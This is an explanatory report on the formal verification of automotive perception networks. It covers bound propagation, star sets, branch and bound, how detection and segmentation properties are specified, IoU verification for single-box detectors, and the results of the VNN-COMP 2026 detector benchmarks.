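# Formal verification of automotive perception networks: what has been proven, at what cost, and at what scale

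## What does it mean to verify a driving perception network?

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. In driver assistance and automated driving, perception networks turn camera images and laser scans into a description of the road, which planning and control software acts on. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) pointed out in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* that methods for checking planning and control existed before methods for checking learned perception. They gave autonomous vehicles as a motivation for their own method and tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits.

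### Inputs, outputs and the limits of testing

An object detector takes a camera image, a grid of pixels with three numbers each (for red, green and blue), and outputs candidate boxes, each with a position, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. A segmentation network takes the same kind of image and assigns every pixel a class, such as road, kerb or sky. A lane network outputs the lane markings, typically as rows of points or as the coefficients of a curve. A fusion network takes a camera image and a lidar scan (a cloud of points whose distances a laser has measured) and usually outputs boxes in three dimensions.

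Even a toy version of such a network has thousands of inputs and outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cut-down relative of the YOLOv2 detector that verification researchers share as a test case. It takes a 52 × 52 image with three values per pixel, or 8,112 numbers, and outputs a 13 × 13 grid with five boxes per cell, or 845 candidate boxes encoded in 21,125 numbers.

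Suppose each of the 8,112 input numbers may stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level out of 255. Nobody would see the difference, yet there are 3 to the power 8,112 such images, roughly a 1 followed by 3,870 zeros. Running the detector on a billion of them would leave almost all of them untested. Correct results on the tested images also do not limit what happens between them, unless someone has separately established how fast the output can change. A single bad image is enough to refute a claim about all the perturbed images, but testing alone cannot prove such a claim.

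### The verification query

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form of the question. A query consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the claim to settle is

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y.

For an image classifier, X is usually a perturbation set, which contains all images within a distance ε of one original image x₀. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value, this set is a box with sides of length 2ε. Y contains every output in which the correct class has the highest score. A detector needs a more complex Y. In the shared YOLO test, for instance, at least one bounding box must still identify the same object with enough confidence.

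The choice of X matters as much as the choice of Y. Kouvaros and Lomuscio compared a brightened digit with the same digit under random noise. The brightened digit, which any person would read correctly, was 17.16 from the original in the ℓ∞ norm, and the noisy one, whose label is arguable, was 16.02 away. A norm-bounded set large enough to include the brightened digit therefore also includes the noisy one, so they defined X by ranges of shift, scale, contrast and brightness instead. With either definition the claim is local. It covers alterations of one image, and a proof for one video frame does not carry over to the next.

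A verifier, the program that tries to settle the query, returns one of three answers. *Proven* means the claim holds for all of X. *Violated* should come with a counterexample, a concrete input in X whose output falls outside Y. *Unknown* means the method could not decide or ran out of time. Competition files describe the counterexample instead of the claim, so "unsat" in their result tables means proven and "sat" means violated.

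A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every property and never reports a violation that does not exist. Unsoundness is the more serious flaw because it can mislead the people who rely on the tool, rather than just leave them without an answer. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, is unsound. It samples the input set, searches around the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports that a property holds if none of these outputs violates it. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound".

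Verifiers that are both sound and complete can take a long time to run. Exact verification of ReLU networks, which most of this work concerns, is NP-hard, so the worst-case time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) says that developers usually give up one of three things: soundness, completeness, or a reasonable running time. Early tools were sound and complete but could run almost indefinitely; later ones mostly gave up completeness. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could need several hours for one input to a network of 300 neurons, while the paper's own incomplete method, CROWN, handled more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one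 processor core. But Reluplex finds the exact size of the smallest harmful perturbation, while CROWN finds only a size below which none exists.

### Bound propagation

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In bound propagation, the verifier computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron that hold for every input in the perturbation set, and uses each layer's limits to compute the next layer's. If the final limits allow only outputs in Y, the property is proven.

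The version that needs the least computation uses plain intervals, and a network with one input and two neurons shows its weakness. Let x lie in [0, 1], let h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x), and let the output be y = h1 − h2. The two neurons always have the same value, so y is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for both h1 and h2. It then computes the lower bound on y as 0 − 1 = −1 and the upper bound as 1 − 0 = 1. The result, y in [−1, 1], is sound but too loose to prove that y stays below 0.5, because two separate intervals do not record that h1 and h2 rise and fall together.

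*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) works through almost the same case, with a network that adds x to −x. Larger networks have this problem too, because slack in the bounds accumulates from layer to layer. Some limits remain however carefully the arithmetic is done. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) includes a robust network that interval analysis fails to prove robust.

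The verifier can avoid this by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input. CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines over the range its input can take. If the input is never negative, both lines are h = x. If it is never positive, both lines are h = 0. If it ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, with slope u/(u − l), and the lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The verifier then substitutes these lines backwards from the output y, layer by layer, until it has upper and lower bounds on y in terms of the network's input alone.

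In the example, x is never negative, so the lines for both neurons are h = x. The upper limit on y is the upper line of h1 minus the lower line of h2, or x − x = 0. The lower limit is 0 by the same calculation, so the verifier gets the exact answer. DeepPoly, a method from 2019, also keeps linear limits on each neuron in terms of earlier ones and gets 0 here.

Widening the input to [−1, 1] gives a worse result. Both neurons can now be on or off, the upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the lower line can be chosen. With x/2 as the lower line, y is bounded between −1/2 and 1/2. With a flat lower line at 0, the bounds are −1 and 1, no better than with intervals. Current tools therefore optimize the slopes. α-CROWN, a successor of CROWN, adjusts them by gradient ascent until the bounds stop improving.

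### Star sets and branch and bound

Star sets keep the dependence in a different form. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, a star set contains all points c + α₁r₁ + … + αₗrₗ, where c is a centre, the r's are directions, and the weights α satisfy a set of linear inequalities. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) applies star sets to images by using images as the centre and directions. Weighted sums are easy to handle because the verifier only has to transform the centre and the directions. According to *NNV* (2020), which presents the main star-set tool, this step takes less computation than with general polyhedra. ReLU is harder to handle, and there are two ways to do it. The exact method cuts the set in two at every neuron that can be both on and off, so the number of pieces can become very large. The approximate method keeps the set whole, adds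 one new weight for each such neuron, and confines it to the triangle between the ReLU curve and the line joining its ends. On the widened example, the exact method gives y = 0 and the approximate method gives [−1/2, 1/2]. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), the exact method is sound and complete for piecewise linear layers, while the approximate method and the still looser "relaxed" versions are only sound.

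Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one. When the bounds on a problem are inconclusive, the verifier splits it into smaller cases and bounds each one. It drops the cases it has proven and splits the rest again, until no cases remain or it finds a counterexample. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of this scheme. A split can divide the range of an input or, as in *Fast and Complete* (2020), separate the cases where a neuron's ReLU is on and off. In the widened example, one split at x = 0 is enough, because both neurons equal x when x ≥ 0 and both equal 0 when x < 0, so y is 0 in either case. A network with n undecided neurons may need up to 2ⁿ cases, so the method depends on bounds tight enough to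 eliminate most of them early.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Bound propagation, star sets and branch and bound all aim to produce a deterministic proof. If the verifier is sound and its code and arithmetic are free of error, such a proof guarantees that the property holds for every input in the set.

Randomized smoothing produces a certificate that holds with high confidence. The method first replaces the network with a smoothed one, whose answer is the majority or median of the original network's answers under random noise. A theorem then guarantees that the smoothed answer cannot change within a certain radius of the input. The radius depends on the probabilities of the various answers under noise, which can only be estimated from a finite number of noisy runs. The estimate, and with it the certificate, has a preset chance of being wrong, such as 1 in 1,000. If the estimate is right, the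 certificate covers every input within the radius, including the worst one an attacker could find. The certificate applies only to the smoothed network, not to the original.

A conformal guarantee is a statement about random samples from the perturbation set. Suppose we draw 999 random images from the set, run the network on each, and record how far each output strays from the original. The chance that the output for one more random image strays further than all 999 is at most 1 in 1,000, because each of the 1,000 draws is equally likely to be the most extreme. The method can be used without knowing the network's internals, which makes it attractive for large models. The NNV team, which entered a conformal method alongside its star sets in the 2026 competition, says that it scales better to larger networks and inputs, "although only probabilistic guarantees can be provided". If harmful images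 make up a millionth of the perturbation set, 999 draws will almost certainly miss them, and the conformal guarantee will still be true.

A figure of 99.9% means different things in smoothing and conformal results. In a smoothing result, it is the confidence that a claim about all inputs is correct, whereas in a conformal result it is the share of random inputs that behave as stated, averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure, so some inputs may behave otherwise.

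### VNN-COMP

Comparing verifiers is hard when each team picks its own networks and machines. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run since 2020 to fix this, and Ladner and colleagues set out the rules of the 2026 edition. Networks come in the ONNX format and properties in VNN-LIB, a language made for specifying them. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams can choose from three machine types, two with a graphics processor and one with 64 processor cores instead.

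Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each query, and these limits may total at most six hours per benchmark, though two benchmarks in the 2026 statistics exceed this cap, at 15.0 and 11.5 hours. The YOLO benchmark has 72 queries, which allows an average of five minutes each. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must provide a counterexample that holds up when the organisers run the network on it.

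α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won the 2026 main track and settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries. However, only the 72 YOLO queries involve an object detector, and nearly a third of the total (1,080) concern small text classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters.

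## What can be specified about boxes, pixel labels and lane lines?

Nobody can write down either the input set X or the set Y of acceptable outputs for the requirement people care about most, that a car's camera network detects every pedestrian. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, explain why. X would have to contain every image that shows a pedestrian, in any weather and from any camera angle, and there is no exact description of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Y depends on where the pedestrians are in each image, and a formula that recovered their positions from the pixels without error would already be a perfect detector. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, also consider it impossible to formally specify correct pedestrian classification.

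Perception networks are difficult to specify because their inputs are pixels. The oldest verification benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and their five inputs are distances, angles and speeds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how its engineers could require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and express this as ranges on those five numbers. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys similar work on traffic law, which turns rules on following distance and overtaking into temporal logic. Those formulas constrain trajectories and distances, so they apply only once perception has found the other road users.

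For perception networks, researchers mostly prove stability around one labelled image. For example, a person has drawn a box around a pedestrian, X contains slightly altered versions of that image, and researchers assume the label stays correct throughout X. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) make this assumption explicit in *Verification for Object Detection*, which studies a network that locates runways, by assuming that none of their perturbations moves the true box. The assumption is reasonable for faint noise or a small change in brightness, but not once X includes images in which the object is no longer visible.

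*Hermes' Seal* (2026) uses another substitute, a finite collection of labelled images with no perturbations. A vehicle has to prove that its detector reaches set levels of precision and recall on each image and finds every object marked as safety-critical. This covers many objects at once, but only on the images in the collection.

### Detectors

Let a detector turn an image x into candidates i = 1, …, k, each with a box bᵢ(x), a confidence sᵢ(x) and a class cᵢ(x). Let b\* and c\* be the true box and class, and τ the confidence below which the system ignores a candidate. The property that the object is still found is then

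∀x ∈ X ∃i: sᵢ(x) ≥ τ and cᵢ(x) = c\*.

The YOLO benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a property of this kind. Ladner and colleagues report that it applies to the raw output tensor, before any candidate is deleted. The formula as written leaves out position, so a detector that reported a pedestrian in every cell of every image would satisfy it. The order of the quantifiers also matters. "∀x ∃i" allows different candidates to find the object in different altered images, while "∃i ∀x" requires the same candidate to find it in all of them, which is stronger but simpler to check.

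The property that the class stays the same takes the candidate i that found the object in the original image and requires

∀x ∈ X: cᵢ(x) = c\*.

This is the usual classifier property applied to one row of the output. It ignores both position and confidence. If sᵢ falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the class may well be unchanged, but the car no longer detects an object there. *ROSAR* (2024), which studies a sonar detector of the YOLOX family, states that a robustness property for such a model has to account for the box proposals, the objectness scores and the class scores.

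Position enters through IoU, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Cohen and colleagues require

∀x ∈ X: IoU(b_top(x), b\*) ≥ t,

where b_top is whichever box has the highest confidence, and they use t = 0.5 in their tests. They call stability of this sort a "minimal requirement". How minimal depends on the object. A box of the right size, shifted sideways by a third of its width, has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with the true box. For a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide that is an error of 20 centimetres, and for a 12-metre lorry seen from the side it is four metres. The property also covers only one object per image, and it sets no minimum for the confidence of the top box.

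None of these formulas excludes phantom objects, which could make a car brake for nothing. The property that no new box appears is

∀x ∈ X ∀i: sᵢ(x) ≥ τ ⇒ ∃j: IoU(bᵢ(x), bⱼ\*) ≥ t,

where the bⱼ\* are the boxes of all labelled objects. Every confident candidate has to overlap something real. A detector that never reports anything passes, so this property is of little use without a proof that the object is still found.

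A proof about the raw tensor does not automatically hold for what the planner receives, because non-maximum suppression (NMS) first deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. Suppose three boxes have equal height, with the true box running from 0 to 3, candidate A from 1 to 4, and a higher-scoring candidate B from 2 to 5. A has an IoU of 0.5 with both the true box and B. If NMS deletes every box whose IoU with a higher-scoring one exceeds 0.45, it removes A and keeps B, which has an IoU of only 0.2 with the true box. The final output then lacks the acceptable box that the raw tensor contained.

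Ordinary NMS only deletes boxes, so a raw-tensor proof that no new box appears still holds after NMS. The top-box property also still holds, because NMS never deletes the box with the highest score. (The networks that Cohen and colleagues test output a single box, so NMS has nothing to delete.) If an image has one labelled object, proving on the raw tensor that some candidate is confident and that every confident candidate overlaps the object is enough to show that the object is still found after NMS. This argument fails for two pedestrians side by side, because NMS may delete one pedestrian's box for overlapping the other's.

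### Pixel labels

A segmentation network gives each pixel the class with the highest score there. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) sorts the pixels into three groups. A pixel is robust if it keeps its original label for every x in X, non-robust if its label changes for every x in X, and unknown if its label changes for some x but not others. When X includes the original image, as it does for noise around x₀, no pixel can be non-robust, because every pixel keeps its label in that image. Non-robust pixels can occur when X excludes the original, for example when it contains only images darkened by at least a certain amount.

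In practice the verifier computes only an interval for each class score, so Hashemi and colleagues also give a working definition. A pixel is unknown if the highest lower limit of any class is not above the upper limits of all other classes. Otherwise, the pixel is robust if the class with that lower limit matches the original prediction, and non-robust if it does not. "Unknown" now also includes pixels whose class never changes but whose bounds are too loose to show it, so many unknown pixels may reflect a weak network or a weak verifier.

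The robustness value summarises the result for an image:

RV = 100 × (number of robust pixels) / (number of pixels).

RV compares the network's predictions with its own prediction on the original image, not with the correct labels, so a network that labels every pixel of every image as road has an RV of 100%.

An average over pixels also gives little information about small objects. In an image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, an RV of 99% leaves up to 20,971 of the 2,097,152 pixels without a proof. A pedestrian who fills 60 × 170 pixels takes up 10,200, or 0.49% of the image, so the network could mislabel every pixel of two such pedestrians and still have an RV of 99%. The RV may understate the network's worst-case performance, because the pixels without a proof might not all fail in the same altered image, and per-pixel intervals cannot show whether they do.

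Robust IoU instead gives every class equal weight. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both have the class in a reference map and are proven to have it throughout X by the number that meet at least one of these conditions. It then averages the results over the classes. Suppose there are 19 classes, and every pixel is robust except those of the one pedestrian in the image. The pedestrian class scores 0, and robust IoU falls to 18/19, or 94.7%, while RV stays at 99.5%. If a second pedestrian, close to the camera and fully robust, covers 40,000 pixels, the class scores 40,000/50,200, or 0.80, and robust IoU rises to 98.9%, even though the first pedestrian's pixels are still not robust.

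Specifying a property for each object would avoid this. For example, the property could require that, for every x in X, at least half of the pixels inside each labelled pedestrian keep the pedestrian label. The intervals used to compute the RV are enough to prove this, by counting the robust pixels inside each pedestrian's outline. However, a plain class map does not contain outlines of individual people, so these would have to be supplied separately.

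### Lanes and waypoints

A network that outputs measurements calls for a tolerance instead of a label. If y(x) is the estimated lateral distance to a lane marking and θ(x) the estimated heading relative to it, the local property is

∀x ∈ X: |y(x) − y\*| ≤ ε and |θ(x) − θ\*| ≤ η.

For a network that outputs waypoints, the points a vehicle should follow, the same form of specification applies to each point, usually with more tolerance further ahead. When lane markings are given as pixel positions, the choice of units matters because one pixel near the horizon covers much more road than one near the bonnet.

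Serrano and colleagues prove a property of this type for a small network that estimates distance to a lane marking. They require an error below 0.25 metres for distances from −3 to −0.37 metres and yaw angles from −0.03 to 0.17 radians, and split this region into 400 cells. A second network generates the image for each distance and angle, so the correct distance is known throughout each cell, not just for one labelled image.

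Whether an error of 0.25 metres is acceptable depends on the controller. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.8 metres on either side. A steady error of 0.25 metres would leave 0.55 metres on one side, which is tolerable on a straight road. At 30 metres per second, a heading error of 0.01 radians, about half a degree, causes a sideways drift of 0.3 metres per second, and an uncorrected car would use up its 0.8 metres in under three seconds. A bound of 0.25 metres per frame also allows the error to change sign, so the estimate could jump by half a metre between two frames. A controller that computes lateral speed from frames 0.05 seconds apart would then calculate 10 metres per second. A controller may therefore need a limit on how fast the error changes, but a property of single frames can only limit the change between two frames to 2ε.

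The tolerance can also come from the control analysis. LinearizeNN, a VNN-COMP benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, concerns an image-based controller for taxiing aircraft that had been approximated with simple linear models. The property is that the network's output stays within a margin of the linear model: A·x + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U. Anyone who has shown that the aircraft behaves well under the linear model with that much uncertainty can use the proof directly.

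### What VNN-LIB can express

A tool can only prove properties that its input language can express, and most tools read VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample rather than the claim, so whoever writes a property has to negate it by hand. For example, "for every x, some candidate is confident" becomes "there is an x for which candidate 1 is not confident, candidate 2 is not confident, …", through all 845 candidates in the YOLO case. Cordeiro and colleagues note that version 1.0 had no notation for whole arrays, so one line of mathematics about a small image could take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

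Version 1.0 also allowed only one network, with one input and one output. Sources disagree about what arithmetic it supported. Cordeiro and colleagues place it within linear arithmetic, while Ladner and colleagues say that it could not express linear arithmetic constraints and that version 2.0 adds nonlinear operations. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), who define version 2.0 in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, say that its arithmetic operations are the same as in version 1.0. Since version 1.0 never had a formal grammar and tools implemented incompatible variants of it, the supported arithmetic probably depended on the tool.

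Benchmark designers worked around these limits by moving part of the property into the network. LinearizeNN's output range depends on the input, so its proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output. A power-grid benchmark has sines and cosines built into its network for the same reason. The file being verified is then no longer the file that runs in the product, a drawback Roy and colleagues point out for queries that merge several networks into one.

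The grammar of version 2.0 has addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or". It lacks the division, minimum and maximum used to define IoU, but a fixed candidate can be checked without them. Multiplying out the fraction turns IoU < t into (1 + t) × intersection < t × (sum of the two box areas). The width of the intersection is the smallest of four differences between right and left edges, and its height is the smallest of four differences between top and bottom edges. A counterexample therefore exists if any of these eight differences is zero or less, or if any of the 16 products of a width and a height is too small. Two of the differences involve only the true box and need no check, which leaves 22 comparisons joined by "or".

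For the top-scoring box, the file has to repeat this for each of 845 candidates, each time adding 844 comparisons to establish that the candidate scores highest. This makes about 730,000 comparisons in all. NMS is harder to specify because whether a box survives depends on which higher-scoring boxes survive. Stating an IoU property in the file also doesn't give the verifier a good way to bound IoU.

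Several other additions suit perception. A network can now have separate outputs for boxes and class scores, and separate inputs for camera and lidar data. A query can include two copies of one network, or two networks with the same structure but different weights, which could be used to check whether a detector compressed for a vehicle's chip still agrees with the original. Two copies also allow properties that need no label, such as monotonicity, which means that a stronger input must not give a weaker output. *veriFIRE* (2026) checks an industrial wildfire detector for monotonicity and for consistency under blur. The verifier settled all the monotonicity queries within the time limit but timed out on many of the blur queries.

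A query must also declare the type of every number. The type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, including the YOLO benchmark, came in both versions of the language, so the YOLO property can be written in version 1.0.

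### Is local robustness the right property?

Many verification researchers doubt that local robustness amounts to safety. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) noted that a property checked at individual points may not hold at unchecked points. Serrano and colleagues add that such proofs do not show which kinds of images a network handles correctly. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* observes that much of the literature defines perturbations using norms, which do not capture even a simple rotation of the image. It calls finding the right property one of the hardest and least discussed problems in the field.

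Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a crash after which the manufacturer admitted that the camera had failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. Proving the network robust around correctly labelled images of other trucks would not have ruled out this failure. Proving that its output for the crash image stayed close to the original output under small changes to the image would only have shown that it kept missing the truck.

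An alternative is global robustness, which requires that any two images within ε of each other get the same class. Girard-Satabin and colleagues call this intractable to verify. It is also too strong, because no classifier that outputs more than one class can satisfy it. On a path of steps no larger than ε from an image of one class to an image of another, the class has to change somewhere. Weaker versions exempt inputs near these class boundaries. But the property in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) still covers every possible input, including meaningless noise, on which a driving network doesn't need to behave well.

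Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual justification for verifying only small regions around known images. A specification should cover the inputs a network will meet in operation, but nobody has a mathematical definition of that set, so these regions are the common approximation. They provide weak coverage. If each pixel may change by only one brightness level, sensor noise alone will put almost every new frame outside all of the regions. Verifying them is also slow. At five minutes per image, the average time allowed in the YOLO benchmark, 10,000 images take 35 days on one machine. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tries to reduce this time by analysing similar inputs in groups, on the grounds that designers want to know about all relevant neighbourhoods, not just one.

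The justification works better if one treats the images as a sample. If a verifier proves stability for 950 of 1,000 images drawn at random from a fleet's recordings, about 95% of further images drawn the same way should be provably stable. This is a statistical claim about how common a deterministic property is, and it covers only the recorded conditions. Engineers can also inspect the counterexamples from failed proofs and train on them. A detector that stops detecting a pedestrian when each pixel changes by one brightness level has a defect. A local proof rules out that defect for one image, but it cannot show that the detector will find pedestrians it has never been checked on.

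## Which properties of object detectors have been proven?

Researchers have deterministically proven two properties of object detectors. For networks that output a single box, Cohen and colleagues proved that the box keeps an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. For the cut-down YOLOv2, several VNN-COMP tools proved that at least one candidate box still detects the object. Both sets of proofs apply to simplified detectors, and neither covers non-maximum suppression.

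### Bounding the overlap with the true box

IoU is hard for verifiers to handle because it divides one area by another and each area is a product, whereas most verification methods rely on linear bounds. Cohen and colleagues therefore split the work into two steps. An existing verifier first computes lower and upper limits for each of the four box coordinates over the perturbation set. A second program, IBP IoU, then looks for the lowest IoU between the true box and any box within these limits. If this IoU is at least the threshold t, the property holds.

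Suppose the true box runs from (0, 0) to (10, 10), and the first step has shown that each predicted coordinate is within 1 of its correct value. The predicted box's left and bottom edges then lie between −1 and 1, and its right and top edges between 9 and 11.

The simplest second step applies interval arithmetic to each operation in the IoU formula. The predicted box's width and height are each between 8 and 12, so its area is between 64 and 144. The width and height of its intersection with the true box are each between 8 and 10, so the intersection's area is between 64 and 100. The union is the sum of the two box areas minus the intersection, so it is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180. The IoU is therefore at least 64/180, or about 0.36, which is too low to prove that it reaches a threshold of 0.5.

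The bound is loose because no single box has both an area of 144 and an intersection of 64. Only the box from (−1, −1) to (11, 11) has an area of 144, and it contains the whole true box, so the intersection is 100. Interval arithmetic fails here for the same reason it failed on h1 − h2 earlier.

Cohen and colleagues find the exact minimum IoU by checking only 16 boxes, the ones with every edge at an end of its interval. Moving one edge of the predicted box toward its true position never lowers the IoU, wherever the other three are held, so the lowest IoU over that edge's interval occurs at one of the interval's two ends. Because this is true of all four edges, no other box can have a lower IoU than the lowest of the 16.

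In the example, the smallest of these boxes runs from (1, 1) to (9, 9), which is inside the true box, and has an IoU of 64/100, or 0.64. The largest has an IoU of 100/144, or 0.69, and a box shifted diagonally by 1 has 81/119, or 0.68. No other possible box has an IoU below 0.64, so the property holds for a threshold of 0.5. If the limits are so wide that the left edge could pass the right one, the box can shrink to nothing and the minimum IoU is 0.

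This minimum is exact for the four intervals, but the network may never produce the worst box. If a perturbation can only slide the whole box sideways by up to 3 units, the IoU never falls below 70/130, or about 0.54. The intervals allow the left edge to be anywhere from −3 to 3 and the right edge anywhere from 7 to 13. They therefore include a box from 3 to 7, which has an IoU of 0.4, so the proof fails even though the property holds.

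A verifier could avoid this by tracking how the outputs vary together, but that can take longer. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) applies a similar idea to keypoint detectors, which locate specific points on an object, by checking the points jointly with mixed-integer programming. On images with overlapping occlusions, the reachable sets were much larger and more complex, and the joint method became slower than the baseline.

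### Results for digits and runways

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on two networks. The first has two convolutional layers and locates a handwritten digit placed at random on a black 90 × 90 image. The second has three convolutional layers and locates a runway in a 256 × 256 colour image. The runway images are synthetic and show approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away. Although shallow, the runway network has about 16.9 million weights, judging by its list of layers, and nearly all are in one fully connected layer. Both networks output only four coordinates, with no classes, confidence scores or competing candidates.

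The tests perturbed the input with noise, brightness and contrast changes. Noise changes every input value independently, and the runway network has 196,608 of them. Brightness adds the same number to every value and contrast multiplies every value by the same factor, so each involves only one varying number. The table gives the share of runway boxes proven to keep an IoU of at least 0.5 when CROWN computes the coordinate limits.

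| Perturbation | Size | Interval arithmetic | Corner check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

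If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one of the 255 brightness steps is about 0.004. On that scale, the noise proofs cover changes of a tenth to a fifth of a step, and the brightness proofs cover changes of one to two steps. On the digit network, the corner check verified every box at a noise of 0.0002 but only 7.7% at 0.0006.

The first step, computing the coordinate limits, matters as much as the second. The method proved no boxes when it used plain intervals for this step. CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that needs less computation than full CROWN, uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. It proved 8.3% of runway boxes at a noise of 0.0004, compared with 97.2% for full CROWN.

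Cohen and colleagues selected only 40 images for each network, and they probably excluded a few from the tests, because some of the percentages don't give a whole number of images out of 40 (97.2% would be 38.9). They ran the tests on a 20-core machine. They plot the run times without stating them in seconds, but report that the IoU step took negligible time compared with CROWN or CROWN-IBP.

Along a simulated approach, the proofs were weakest when the aircraft was far from the runway. With a brightness change of 0.002, the guaranteed IoU for one distant frame was only 0.34. Cohen and colleagues call this a design flaw and suggest adding a safety net or using certified training. For any detector, the same error in pixels reduces the overlap more when the box is small. If each coordinate can be off by 1 pixel, the lowest IoU is 0.90 for a box 40 pixels wide and high, 0.64 for 10 pixels and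 0.36 for 5. A road detector would have the same difficulty with distant pedestrians.

### The VNN-COMP detector benchmarks

The 2026 competition had three detector benchmarks. The reduced YOLOv2 was in the main track. The other two, the traffic-sign detector CCTSDB-YOLO and a network from Collins Aerospace, were in the extended track, which contains benchmarks that fewer than half the teams voted to include. The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN, which no other tool beat on any of the three benchmarks. The results come from the appendix of the report by Ladner and colleagues.

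| Benchmark | Input values that vary | Queries | Proven | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced YOLOv2 | probably all 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN completed most of the YOLO proofs in about 2.2 seconds each, and a handful in four to seven. NeuralSAT and Vibecheck each proved 64 of the same queries, and PyRAT proved 50. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that bounds the network without splitting and ran without a graphics processor, proved eight, each in about two minutes. The proofs may be fast partly because the property requires only one candidate to detect the object. A verifier can therefore succeed by showing that one particular candidate always stays confident and keeps its class, without checking the other 844.

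The number of input values that vary in this benchmark is not entirely clear. The report's summary table lists between 1 and 308, but it gives the same range for a benchmark about database and video-streaming software, so this is probably a copying error. The benchmark's description refers to bounded perturbations of the input image, which has 8,112 values. It does not give their size, so the 66 proofs cannot be compared with the noise levels that Cohen and colleagues tested.

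The network's training probably made it easier to verify. Its designers trained it on images altered to mislead it (adversarial training) and added an ℓ1 penalty, which usually drives many weights towards zero. Verification might well produce fewer proofs for a detector of the same size with ordinary training.

The competition does not yet require tools to output proofs that others can check, so agreement between tools is useful but not conclusive evidence. Across the whole main track, the organisers marked 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as incorrect or missing a counterexample, one of α,β-CROWN's, and none of Vibecheck's. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

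The CCTSDB-YOLO benchmark uses a network with about 100,000 parameters and varies only two input values. The organisers' report does not explain what these values control because the organisers had not yet received a description of the benchmark. Four tools each settled all 39 queries, proving the property in 11 and finding violations in 28. With only two varying values, a verifier can divide the input set into a 100 by 100 grid and bound the network on each square, which gives 10,000 easy problems. Splitting every input this way is infeasible with 8,112 varying values, since halving each range just once would give 2^8,112 boxes.

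The Collins Aerospace benchmark is at the other extreme. Its network has 1.8 million parameters, and its 1.2 million varying input values match the number of values in a 640 × 640 colour image (1,228,800). Four tools each found counterexamples to all six queries, within time limits that averaged an hour. A tool can find a counterexample by searching, without computing any bounds, so these results don't show whether any of them could prove a true property of a network with this many varying inputs.

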